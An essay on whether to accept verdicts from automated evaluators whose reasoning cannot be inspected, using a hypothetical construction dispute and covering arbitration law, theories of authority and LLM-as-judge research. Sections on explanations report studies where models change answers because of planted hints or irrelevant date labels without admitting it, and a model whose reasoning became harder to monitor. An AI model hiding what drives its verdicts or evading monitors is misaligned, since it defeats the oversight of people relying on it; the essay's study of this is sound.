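# Accepting verdicts from automated evaluators whose reasoning cannot be inspected

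## Automated evaluators, verdicts and what it means to defer

An automated evaluator is a computer system that applies a standard to a case and returns a verdict, which may be a grade, a score, a finding, or a decision for one side. Schools use such systems to mark essays, insurers to predict how long a patient will need care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. At least one arbitration body now offers a system that drafts decisions in commercial disputes. People can be evaluators too, and most of the rules for accepting a doubtful verdict developed around human judges, examiners and arbitrators.

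Many evaluators also supply stated reasons, which are explanations of the verdict that may not describe what produced it. An evaluator is unreviewable when the people affected cannot examine the process behind its verdict, even if it supplies stated reasons. This may be because the vendor keeps the process secret, or because the model's own engineers cannot fully explain how it works.

In a hypothetical dispute, a subcontractor has finished its part of a building and the main contractor has paid the agreed price. The subcontractor now claims another 40,000 dollars for 400 hours of extra work at the contract rate of 100 dollars an hour. The contractor answers that it never ordered any extra work, and that the agreed price covered these tasks anyway. Neither side wants a hearing. Both would file only documents (the contract, emails, timesheets and photographs), and one proposes an AI system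 as the judge.

### How a case becomes a verdict

The simplest evaluator is a fixed formula. Someone writes the rule in advance, the system fills in the inputs, and the same inputs always give the same answer. For example, multiplying hours by rate turns 400 hours at 100 dollars an hour into 40,000 dollars, but it can't determine whether a two-line email from the site manager counted as an order. When a formula gives a wrong answer, the fault is usually in the rule or an input, and anyone who has both can look for it.

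Developers train a scoring model on cases that people have already marked, converting each case into numbers. The model predicts a mark for every case, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to bring the predictions closer to the human marks. A common version looks for the weights *w* that minimize the sum of (*f_w*(*x_i*) − *y_i*)², where *x_i* is a past case, *y_i* the mark a person gave it and *f_w*(*x_i*) the model's prediction. The fitted model then predicts the mark for a new case. Contract law does not appear in that sum, so a model fitted to old construction awards would estimate what arbitrators tended to award on files like this one, including any bad habits. Human graders do have such habits. In law exams, their grades rise with the length of the answer and with legible handwriting, according to Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, an overview of how people and machines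 grade legal answers.

The third kind uses a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to instructions. The operator supplies the case, an instruction and often a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, the state education department's page on its school tests, has a short rubric for essays in grades 3 to 5, with up to four points for developing an idea and up to three for standard English. The instruction can be just as short. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used one that told a model it was a teacher grading a quiz, gave it the question, the student's answer, a correct answer and an incorrect one, and required a verdict of CORRECT or INCORRECT. For the 40,000 dollar claim, a rubric might have three criteria: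 whether the contractor instructed the work, whether the original price already included it, and whether the timesheets support 400 hours.

Real systems mix different kinds of evaluator. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, has a language model score several dimensions of an answer against a reference solution. The scores add up to a total out of 100, which a fixed rule converts to the German scale of 0 to 18. A pass is 4 points, or 50 out of 100. A reader can redo the conversion by hand, but can't check the model's reading of the answer in the same way.

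How well language models do this depends heavily on the task. In the quiz experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with one human rater on 90.2 percent of a sample of 235 responses and with a second on 86.0 percent. But the same model graded the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal badly, as *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored the papers, all written by AI systems, higher than the official committee did. It largely missed the legal weaknesses the committee had found, and it gave one of the weakest papers 85 points and the best 90. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models on research and coding tasks and also found substantial noise in how they checked work against detailed rubrics.

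These comparisons use human marks as the benchmark, but human marks also vary. Nagl cites a German study in which 15 or 16 graders each marked the same 15 exam scripts with access to the model solution. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Nagl also points out that computer scientists treat an automatic grade as a prediction of the human grade, while lawyers require it to apply a stated standard to the answer and justify the result. The legal meaning suits a dispute over money better. A verdict is correct if it is what the standard requires given the material filed. Agreement with a human evaluator is evidence that the verdict is correct, but not proof.

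### Right, acted on, binding, legitimate

Suppose the system awards the subcontractor the full 40,000 dollars. The contractor might believe the verdict is right, pay the money, have a legal duty to pay it, or regard the verdict as legitimate, meaning that the evaluator had the standing to decide and did so in an acceptable way. Any one of these can be true when another is not.

The familiar case is believing a verdict without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to do something. Its example of a theoretical authority is a doctor giving a diagnosis. A patient can fully accept the diagnosis and still decline the operation.

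People can act on a verdict without believing it. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a press investigation recounted in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, by the Oxford law professor Cofone, managers set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the tool's predictions. An employee with that target has a reason to follow the prediction whether or not she believes it. Patients lost coverage for care that their own doctors considered necessary.

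A verdict can also bind when everyone accepts that it is wrong. In *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd* (2000), a main contractor and a subcontractor on an English building project had claims against each other. An adjudicator, appointed to decide the dispute quickly, ordered the main contractor to pay roughly £208,000. He had subtracted the payments already made from the full adjusted contract sum, overlooking the retention, the 5 percent of the price that the main contractor could hold back until later. On the main contractor's figures, correcting this meant that the subcontractor owed it about £141,000. The Court of Appeal agreed that the award was wrong but held that it was binding, because the adjudicator had answered "the right question in the wrong way". His decision would have had no legal effect if he had answered a question that nobody had put to him.

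A verdict may be accurate and still lack legitimacy. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, describes the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge cited a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how it had reached the score. Someone could think the score a fair estimate and still object to a six-year sentence that rested partly on it. Chesterman's explanation is that medicine can license a drug on trial results while its mechanism remains unclear, whereas the legitimacy of a court decision depends partly on the process behind it. Legitimacy in this sense is more than popularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes the descriptive use of the word, which refers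 to what people believe about an authority, from the normative use. In the normative sense, people can be wrong to accept an evaluator or wrong to reject one.

### Deference

To defer is to act on a verdict because of who or what gave it, without first checking that it is right. The contractor defers if it pays 40,000 dollars because the agreed evaluator reached that verdict. If it pays because its own surveyor went through the emails and timesheets and found that it owes the money, it has agreed with the verdict rather than deferred to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's similar description of obedience as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it".

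Most theorists of authority describe the reason to act that a directive creates as content-independent, meaning that it comes from the directive's source and would still exist if the directive had been different. Joseph Raz's influential account adds that an authoritative directive is also a reason to set aside certain other reasons. This exclusion has limits. A manager's instruction settles how an employee spends the afternoon even if another task would be more efficient, but it may not settle whether she should do something dangerous.

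In the building dispute, this describes fairly exactly what the contractor would be taking on. After an adverse verdict, it could no longer count the claim that the site manager's email was not an order as a reason to withhold payment, because it had handed that question to the system. It would still have a reason to withhold payment if the system had ruled on a different contract. The *Bouygues* judges drew nearly the same distinction.

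None of this makes deference wise. The staff who used nH Predict may have deferred to it very consistently, but whether an evaluator deserves deference depends on other things, such as the parties' consent, a tested record of reliability, or public authority.

### Finality, and why it has to cover mistakes

Finality is the rule that a verdict stands even if a later reader would have decided otherwise. A verdict can be binding without being final. Under section 108 of the British statute that governed *Bouygues*, the adjudicator's decision bound the parties only until a court, an arbitrator or their own agreement settled the dispute permanently. The loser had to pay first but could argue the case again afterwards. An arbitrator's decision, called an award, is normally final. A court can enforce it, and can cancel it only on limited legal grounds.

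An exception for mistakes would defeat the purpose of making verdicts final. Suppose the parties agree that the verdict is final provided it is correct, and the losing contractor says it is incorrect. Someone must then go through the emails and timesheets again, which the rule was meant to prevent. When both sides know the verdict is correct, finality adds little because the contractor owed the money anyway. It matters mainly when the verdict is wrong or the parties cannot agree whether it is.

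If a second decision on a small claim costs the loser 5,000 dollars and 40,000 dollars are at stake, trying again is worth the price whenever the chance of a different result exceeds one in eight. Given how widely the correctors of those German scripts disagreed, a loser could easily believe the chance was that high. If the second decision reversed the first, the new loser could make the same calculation.

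The second evaluator may be wrong too. In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the justices of the US Supreme Court were "infallible only because we are final". He observed that a higher court's reversal does not prove that it did better justice, and that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse a good share of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

Jackson's joke has a serious point, but taken literally it would mean that a final verdict cannot be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart resisted that conclusion by contrasting law with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer rules. Judges have some discretion where the rules do not settle a case, but *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart denied this turns adjudication into such a game. Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, objects that the usual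 view leads to a contradiction, because it implies that it can be legally correct to do what is not legally correct. The puzzle seems manageable for parties to a contract, because a separate agreement to accept the evaluator's decision can require them to pay the 40,000 dollars even if the subcontract did not.

Finality need not cover every mistake. Exceptions under the existing rules include decisions that answer the wrong question and can include slips that the adjudicator promptly admits. The trade magazine *Building* reports a case in which an adjudicator forgot to allow for payments already made and issued a corrected decision within three hours of the first. A judge upheld the correction. The *Bouygues* adjudicator, by contrast, insisted that his figures reflected his intention. The subcontractor in that dispute was also in liquidation, which the parties' rules had not dealt with. Money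 paid to it would have gone to its creditors, and the main contractor would have had little hope of recovering it. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal but suspended the payment.

### What to settle before agreeing

The 40,000 dollar dispute is close to a service already on the market. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles two-party construction and commercial cases on documents alone. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports, and both sides must opt in. The software drafts a proposed award; a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the final one. In the invented case nobody has yet fixed such terms, so both companies need answers to these questions:

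- What precisely is the evaluator to decide? "Did the contractor order the extra work, and for how many hours?" is narrower than "what does the contractor owe?"
- Does the system give the verdict, or draft it for a person who has the time and the power to change it?
- What will each side be able to see: the instructions, the system's summary of its documents, the draft, the reasons?
- Who corrects an obvious slip, such as reading 40 hours as 400, and by what deadline?
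- Is the verdict final, or binding only until a court or arbitrator looks again?
- Which mistakes is each side prepared to live with?

The subcontractor should also ask whether it could absorb a verdict that awards it nothing, with no second chance, and how quickly it could collect on a favourable one. Following *Bouygues*, the contractor should also ask whether the subcontractor would still be solvent if the contractor paid now and won later. Either party can then refuse, negotiate the terms, or ask for a human evaluator instead.

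A student whose exam is marked by a system that her school or state chose can do none of that. She had no say in the rubric or in how much error to tolerate. Neither did the Massachusetts pupils who wrote the roughly 1,400 essays that an automated system mis-scored, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Because she never agreed to accept the system's marks, any case for making her do so has to rest on the system's reliability and on the authority of whoever imposed it.

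## Establishing what can and cannot be inspected

Before agreeing to anything, the contractor in the building dispute asks the provider of the AI system how it would decide whether anyone ordered the extra work. The provider answers that it can't show the system's reasoning. This could mean that the provider is protecting a trade secret, that only a statistician could follow the explanation, or that nobody, including the engineers, has an explanation. The contractor needs to find out which, because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. For example, a court can order a company to hand over documents, but it can't make the company explain a neural network that its own engineers don't understand.

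### Why the reasoning is closed

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the way large machine-learning systems work. Chesterman similarly distinguishes proprietary, complex and natural opacity. More mundanely, perhaps nobody recorded the reasoning, or the operator recorded it and keeps it private.

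Secrecy is in principle the easiest obstacle to overcome, because someone already has the information. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials, staff performance records and information about how its internal AI review board works, in the litigation over the nH Predict tool. Cofone points out that the order did not require the company to publish its source code, and that some of the most useful facts about the tool were not about code. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed its denials won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. The people who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so the tool's overall error rate could be much lower than nine in ten, but the figure would still have given any buyer a reason to look further.

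Vendors also argue that people who know the criteria will game them. Cofone replies that this holds only if people can change what the system measures, can do so easily, and don't really improve their position by doing it. A subcontractor who learns that the system looks for signed instructions will start collecting signatures, which a careful contract would have required anyway. The building companies can usefully ask a vendor what this particular disclosure would compromise. They don't need a court to do so, since neither has agreed to use the system yet and both can make disclosure a condition.

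When the parties cannot understand a system because they lack expertise, they need an expert. Some systems become hard to follow because different people add to them over many years, but a specialist can still work out what they do, and judges routinely rely on specialists for such questions. If the provider sends the contractor a spreadsheet of several hundred weights, a statistician could say which facts in the file matter most. But an expert who charges 8,000 dollars would use up a fifth of the amount in dispute, so the parties might share one or choose a simpler system.

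Even experts cannot fully explain how some systems work with current methods. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers could not explain how it came up with its strategies, although nobody was hiding anything from them. Developers of such a system can still describe its training data, its error rates and the tests they ran, and Cofone is right that a partial explanation is worth having.

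Vendors of such systems sometimes offer software that explains individual verdicts afterwards. One well-known method, LIME, builds a simple linear model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. A rejected loan applicant might learn from it that a higher income would have changed the result. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object that the method would weight the factors differently for another applicant, because a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere. If the real rule were *y* = *x*², for example, the line touching it would have a slope of 2 at *x* = 1 and a slope of 6 at *x* = 3. Each slope is a fair approximation of the rule only near its own point.

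SHAP, another popular method, divides a prediction among the inputs the way game theorists divide a shared bill. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a taxi ride that costs Alice 10 dollars alone, Bob 15 dollars alone, and 20 dollars together. Alice adds 10 dollars if she books first and 5 if she joins Bob, so her share is the average, 7.50, and Bob's is 12.50. SHAP could likewise attribute part of an award to the emails and part to the timesheets. The shares would add up correctly, but they would not show how the system processed the emails.

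Missing records are a different problem, because the reasoning or the conditions behind it may once have been available. Juries, for instance, generally don't have to give reasons, and an AI operator may not save the instructions, model version or intermediate text. Better logging solves this only for future cases. Running the system again may not reconstruct the lost run, since identical inputs can produce different outputs and explanations, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The parties should therefore require a process record from the start, showing which system, version, instructions and inputs produced the verdict. Cryptographic methods can make later tampering with that record detectable.

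The operator may also have the reasoning and keep it private. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer, and some services show users only the answer. A contract term or a court order could require the operator to release the chain of thought. In the building dispute, it might contain a long discussion of whether the site manager's email was an order, and the contractor would have to decide how much to believe it.

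### When the evaluator gives reasons

A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its verdict, by producing likely text from the text that came before. This procedure does not guarantee that the explanation describes the computation behind the verdict. If the verdict comes first, it is part of the text from which the model generates its reasons, so the explanation may argue for the verdict rather than describe how the model reached it.

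Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that more capable models may produce more plausible reasoning without becoming more faithful. Asking for reasons may also influence the decision, so a system could decide some cases differently when it explains its verdicts than when it doesn't.

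The usual way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential version of this experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent. Both models are now old, but researchers have since used the same design on many others.

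*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained weights anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. Others said that the model itself had chosen it earlier, or that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. It was 79.4 percent for hints about the unauthorized answer key, but only 35.5 percent for hints about the model's supposed earlier answer.

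These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's to measure progress, because Young's hints were more explicit. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8 percent in Young's. The figures also depend on the marking method. A second method, applied to the same cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. A vendor that advertises a faithfulness score should have to say which hints it planted and how it identified acknowledgments.

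Young also compared the private reasoning with the answer that a user would see. Words associated with the hint appeared in the private reasoning in about 87.5 percent of the switched cases, and in the visible answer in about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Counting keywords is crude, since a model can mention a hint while rejecting it, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. The gap matters to the building companies because the reasons in an award correspond to the visible answer. An operator that withholds the chain of thought may be withholding the only mention of what changed the verdict.

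However, these models were answering exam questions rather than judging someone else's work. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges. Each had to choose the better of two answers to the same question, or of two pieces of creative writing, and briefly explain why. The researchers attached invented labels to both texts, then swapped the labels without changing the texts, which should not affect a sound judge's choice.

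Labels giving the age of the text had large effects. On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. None of its explanations mentioned the dates. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and again no explanation mentioned the dates. Labels giving the author's gender had almost no effect.

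Alibaba's Qwen3-235B also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations on the factual questions, yet swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed its choices. An explanation can therefore omit factors that affected a choice or include ones that had little effect. The experiment used only 100 pairs for each condition, and newer models have replaced all six judges, so its percentages are weak evidence about systems sold today. However, a buyer could repeat the experiment on a current system in an afternoon.

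An irrelevant influence on an arbitration system would probably be less obvious than a label in its instructions. The system might, for example, retrieve an email chain and infer from its tone which company the sender favoured. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked the models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of somebody's preferences. The evidence was either a summary that stated the preference or emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. It arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, the step by which a model fetches outside information.

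Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this decision less often when the material came through a tool, with drops ranging from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often.

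This is a stricter standard than checking whether the reasoning mentions the preference, so low rates are less surprising here than in Young's experiment. Gema and colleagues also did not test whether the reasoning caused the answer. But the comparison between routes is worrying for document-only arbitration, where almost everything that could sway the system is in raw material it must fetch and interpret.

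### What explanations are still good for

Planted hints have a weakness as a method. As models improve, they may stop falling for hints, which leaves researchers with fewer switched answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of people and asked for judgments such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's answer on a similar case, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

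gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, for example, it removes a fifth of the errors, which is a gain of 20 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. However, 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong.

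A more direct check is to have the model predict how a change to its input will affect its output, then make the change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models to classify a text, edit it just enough to reverse their own classification, and then classify the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness across his 12 models, and Mayne and colleagues found a mixed one, so a larger model can't be relied on to explain itself more faithfully.

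Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify their key reasons before making the edit. The edits then looked more like a person's, but they reversed the classification less consistently. The tasks were two-way choices, much simpler than a construction dispute. Even so, an operator that asks its system for tidier explanations could make them more persuasive but less informative.

Faithfulness also does not necessarily improve from one version to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's technical documentation called this a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has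 tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI cautioned that most of the evidence came from tests in which its staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. The company also found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. None of these tests measured how well Astra explains a legal verdict, but the results do mean that the parties can't assume a favourable test of one version's reasoning applies to its replacement.

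Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen without written steps. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer follow the reasoning steps at all.

### Can reasons justify a verdict they did not cause?

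Some philosophers and lawyers think this search for the true cause is misguided. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood to get a free test for an infection. That reason explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without putting other patients at risk.

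Courts mostly concern themselves with normative reasons, the ones that justify a decision. An American appeal judge checks the trial judge's written opinion for legal errors and does not ask whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, privately sympathizes with the police. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, apply the same idea to automated decisions. They argue that people also misdescribe their own motives, so if an AI system can state justifying reasons as well as a human official can, only the quality of those reasons matters. They are answering Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that the reasons that matter in administrative law are the ones the decision-maker actually considered.

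In an easy case, Slosser and Olsen seem right. Suppose the draft award says that the site manager told the subcontractor by email to build an extra stairwell, that the original price did not include it, and that the timesheets show 400 hours on it. The contractor can check each statement against the file. If all of them hold and the contract requires nothing else, it owes 40,000 dollars, even if the system actually favored the subcontractor's documents because they had later dates. The contractor can check the reasons as it would a proof, without knowing how the system arrived at them.

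But suppose the timesheets are so unclear that a careful reader could defend any figure from 250 to 400 hours. The system could then write respectable reasons for awarding either 25,000 or 40,000 dollars. If an irrelevant date led it to choose the higher figure, checking those reasons would not reveal that. Babic and colleagues accept that a decision may have more than one justification. Unfortunately, people most need an evaluator in disputes like this one, where the evidence supports a range of answers.

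Their own analogy also has an exception. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, however good the judge's opinion was. A preference for recent dates involves no dishonesty, but like a bribe, it is unrelated to the merits, and a party that knew about it could exploit it. The contractor has good reason to care about such an influence even when it can't fault the written award.

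Checking a second case can reveal an inconsistency that the stated reasons for the first one hide. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone reading only the first answer might have accepted the principle as a justification, but the model did not apply it consistently.

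Babic and colleagues could reasonably reply that they never proposed trusting a single explanation. They require a system to be reliable as well as justifiable, and would examine the pattern of its outcomes. They also think people should supply the justification, because machines shouldn't choose between moral principles. On that view, a human arbitrator who signs the award must be able to defend its reasons as her own. That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need to check for influences that appear in neither her reasons nor the system's explanation.

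The contractor can therefore treat the stated reasons as an argument to check against the file, but those reasons are poor evidence that nothing else affected the verdict.

### What the parties can ask to see

After negotiation, the provider agrees to share its instructions and rubric in confidence, identify the model version, and keep a process record. It will also let either company pay for further runs on the same file or an altered copy. It still refuses to release the chain of thought, which is a real loss because hints appeared there much more often than in the visible answers. But the companies can learn a good deal from the rest, even without access to the model's weights.

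| What to inspect | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the system received the complete file and the right contract, and whether it saw anything it should not have, such as a settlement offer | Which documents affected the verdict |
| Rubric and instructions | The standard the operator told the system to apply, including any missing criterion | Whether the system followed the standard, and how it interpreted vague terms |
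| Version | Which model and settings produced the verdict, and whether earlier test results concern the same system | How that version works internally |
| Output, including stated reasons | Wrong arithmetic, misquoted documents, and reasons that do not support the result | Influences that the reasons leave out |
| Repeat runs on the same file | How often the verdict or the explanation changes although the case has not | A bias that pushes every run in the same direction |
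| Altered inputs | Whether a chosen change, such as swapping the dates on two documents, moves the verdict | Influences that nobody thought to test, and the internal process behind any change |

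## Agreeing in advance to be bound: what consent justifies

The provider has shown the two building companies everything it is willing to show, and now sends them a one-page agreement to accept whatever the system decides about the 40,000 dollars. Suppose the contractor signs, and the system awards the subcontractor the full amount. The contractor's surveyor then reviews the file and concludes that the site manager never ordered any extra work. On her reading, the contractor owes nothing, but it has promised to pay. Philosophers and courts have long asked whether such a promise is a good reason to pay and what would release the loser from it. They had human arbitrators in mind, and only some of their answers apply to an opaque system.

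### How a mistaken verdict can be a reason to pay

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used this kind of case to explain authority in general. In his article "Authority and Justification" (1985), two people refer a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by her decision. Before she decides, each has reasons to act one way or another. In the building dispute, these come from the wording of the email, the terms of the subcontract and the hours on the timesheets. Raz calls them dependent reasons, because the arbitrator's decision should depend on them. She isn't free, for example, to add 10,000 dollars because she wants more small firms in the trade.

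Once an arbitrator has decided, her decision replaces the reasons she weighed instead of joining them. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, reports Raz's argument that some reasons would otherwise count twice. If the arbitrator has already weighed an email, a party that adds her decision to its own view of the email counts the email twice. Courts apply a similar idea under the doctrine of res judicata, which stops a party from relying again on a claim that a court has already decided.

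A decision can replace the parties' reasons only if they can tell what it requires without reopening the argument. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) gives the example of two farmers who disagree about how to divide some land. If an arbitrator tells them to divide it fairly, that doesn't help, because they were already arguing about what was fair. Telling them to divide it exactly midway between the boundary fences settles the matter. Similarly, an award of "27,000 dollars by 30 June" would settle the building dispute, but "a fair price for any work the contractor ordered" would not.

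An arbitrator's decision can therefore be binding even if it states only a figure. Raz requires the decision to rest on the right reasons but doesn't require the arbitrator to state them, so a system whose reasoning can't be inspected could satisfy his account. It could also fail to satisfy it without anyone noticing, for example by favouring documents with later dates, as some language models did when researchers swapped the date labels on two answers.

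Under Raz's normal justification thesis, one person has authority over another if the other would probably act more in line with the reasons that already apply to him by following her directives than by deciding for himself. She doesn't have to know more than he does. In Hershovitz's example, a doctor named Dave is ill, and a second doctor knows slightly less about his illness but is not emotionally involved in it. Dave may do better to let her choose his medicine. The contractor may likewise know more about building work than any arbitrator, but it has 40,000 dollars at stake, which gives it a motive to read the email in its own favour.

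The contractor benefits from being bound only when it disagrees with the evaluator. Suppose that in disputes like this one the evaluator picks the right side 85 percent of the time, the contractor does so 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 disputes they would disagree about 36 times, and the evaluator would be right in about 71 percent of those disagreements. A contractor that obeyed only the verdicts it agreed with would lose this advantage entirely. The advantage depends on the evaluator being more accurate, which nobody has yet shown in the invented dispute.

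Accuracy also doesn't entitle anyone to the contractor's money. Himma (2007) makes roughly this objection to Raz's thesis in his title, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*. An excellent surveyor across the street can't send the contractor a binding bill, because the contractor never agreed to be bound by her judgment, as it did with the system's. The subcontractor gave up its chance to argue the claim in court in return for that promise, and each side expected the other to accept a verdict it disliked. If the system had awarded nothing, the contractor would have held the subcontractor to that verdict.

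Philosophers disagree about how much consent contributes to authority. Raz's arbitrator has authority because the parties agreed, but his general theory doesn't require agreement. Some critics thought the theory therefore missed a special connection between rulers and the people they rule, and in *The Problem of Authority* Raz considered whether consent might create that connection. The working paper *The Arbitration Conception of Authority, Law as Integrity and Normative Positivism* proposes an "arbitrator model" of legal authority as a rival to Raz's. Two companies can avoid some of this debate by writing into their contract that the verdict replaces their claims. They would still be unwise to sign without some reason to expect accurate verdicts.

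### Which mistakes release the loser

Raz allows the parties to ignore an arbitrator's decision if someone bribed her, if she was drunk while considering the case, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turns up. They can establish any of these without weighing the original arguments again. The contractor, for example, can prove a bribe with a bank record and doesn't need to settle whether the email was an order.

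Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. If exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, though it may be off by very little. Another total might be off by several thousand without anyone noticing unless they redid the sum. Raz leaves open whether a clear mistake cancels a decision's authority. If it does, the arbitrator can still do her job, because the parties can spot such a mistake without redoing her work. If great mistakes cancelled it too, the parties would have to redo her work to find them.

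An award of 60,000 dollars on a 40,000 dollar claim would be a clear mistake. But the contractor would have to pay a 40,000 dollar award based on a generous reading of the email, even if that award were a serious mistake.

American law draws the line in a similar place. Under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that governs most commercial arbitration in the United States, a court may set aside an award in these situations:

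- A party obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means.
- An arbitrator was corrupt or showed "evident partiality".
- The arbitrators refused to hear material evidence, refused to postpone the hearing despite good cause, or otherwise misbehaved in a way that damaged a party's rights.
- The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

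Section 11 adds a power to correct an evident miscalculation of figures, which is close to what Raz calls a clear mistake. Neither section has a general exception for new evidence. If the contractor finds a helpful photograph after the award, it is normally too late to use it, although the contractor might have a case if the subcontractor had fraudulently concealed the photograph.

The parties can't use the Act to get a fuller review from a federal court. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and the toy company disputed the cost of cleaning up a contaminated site. Their arbitration agreement required the court to set aside any award that contained an error of law or lacked substantial evidence. The US Supreme Court refused to apply that term. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026), a legal article on AI-generated awards, quotes the Court's conclusion that the Act's text "compels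 a reading of the §§ 10 and 11 categories as exclusive". The justices left open the possibility of wider review under state law. But a company that accepts a doubtful evaluator expecting a federal judge to catch the mistakes is probably making a bad bargain.

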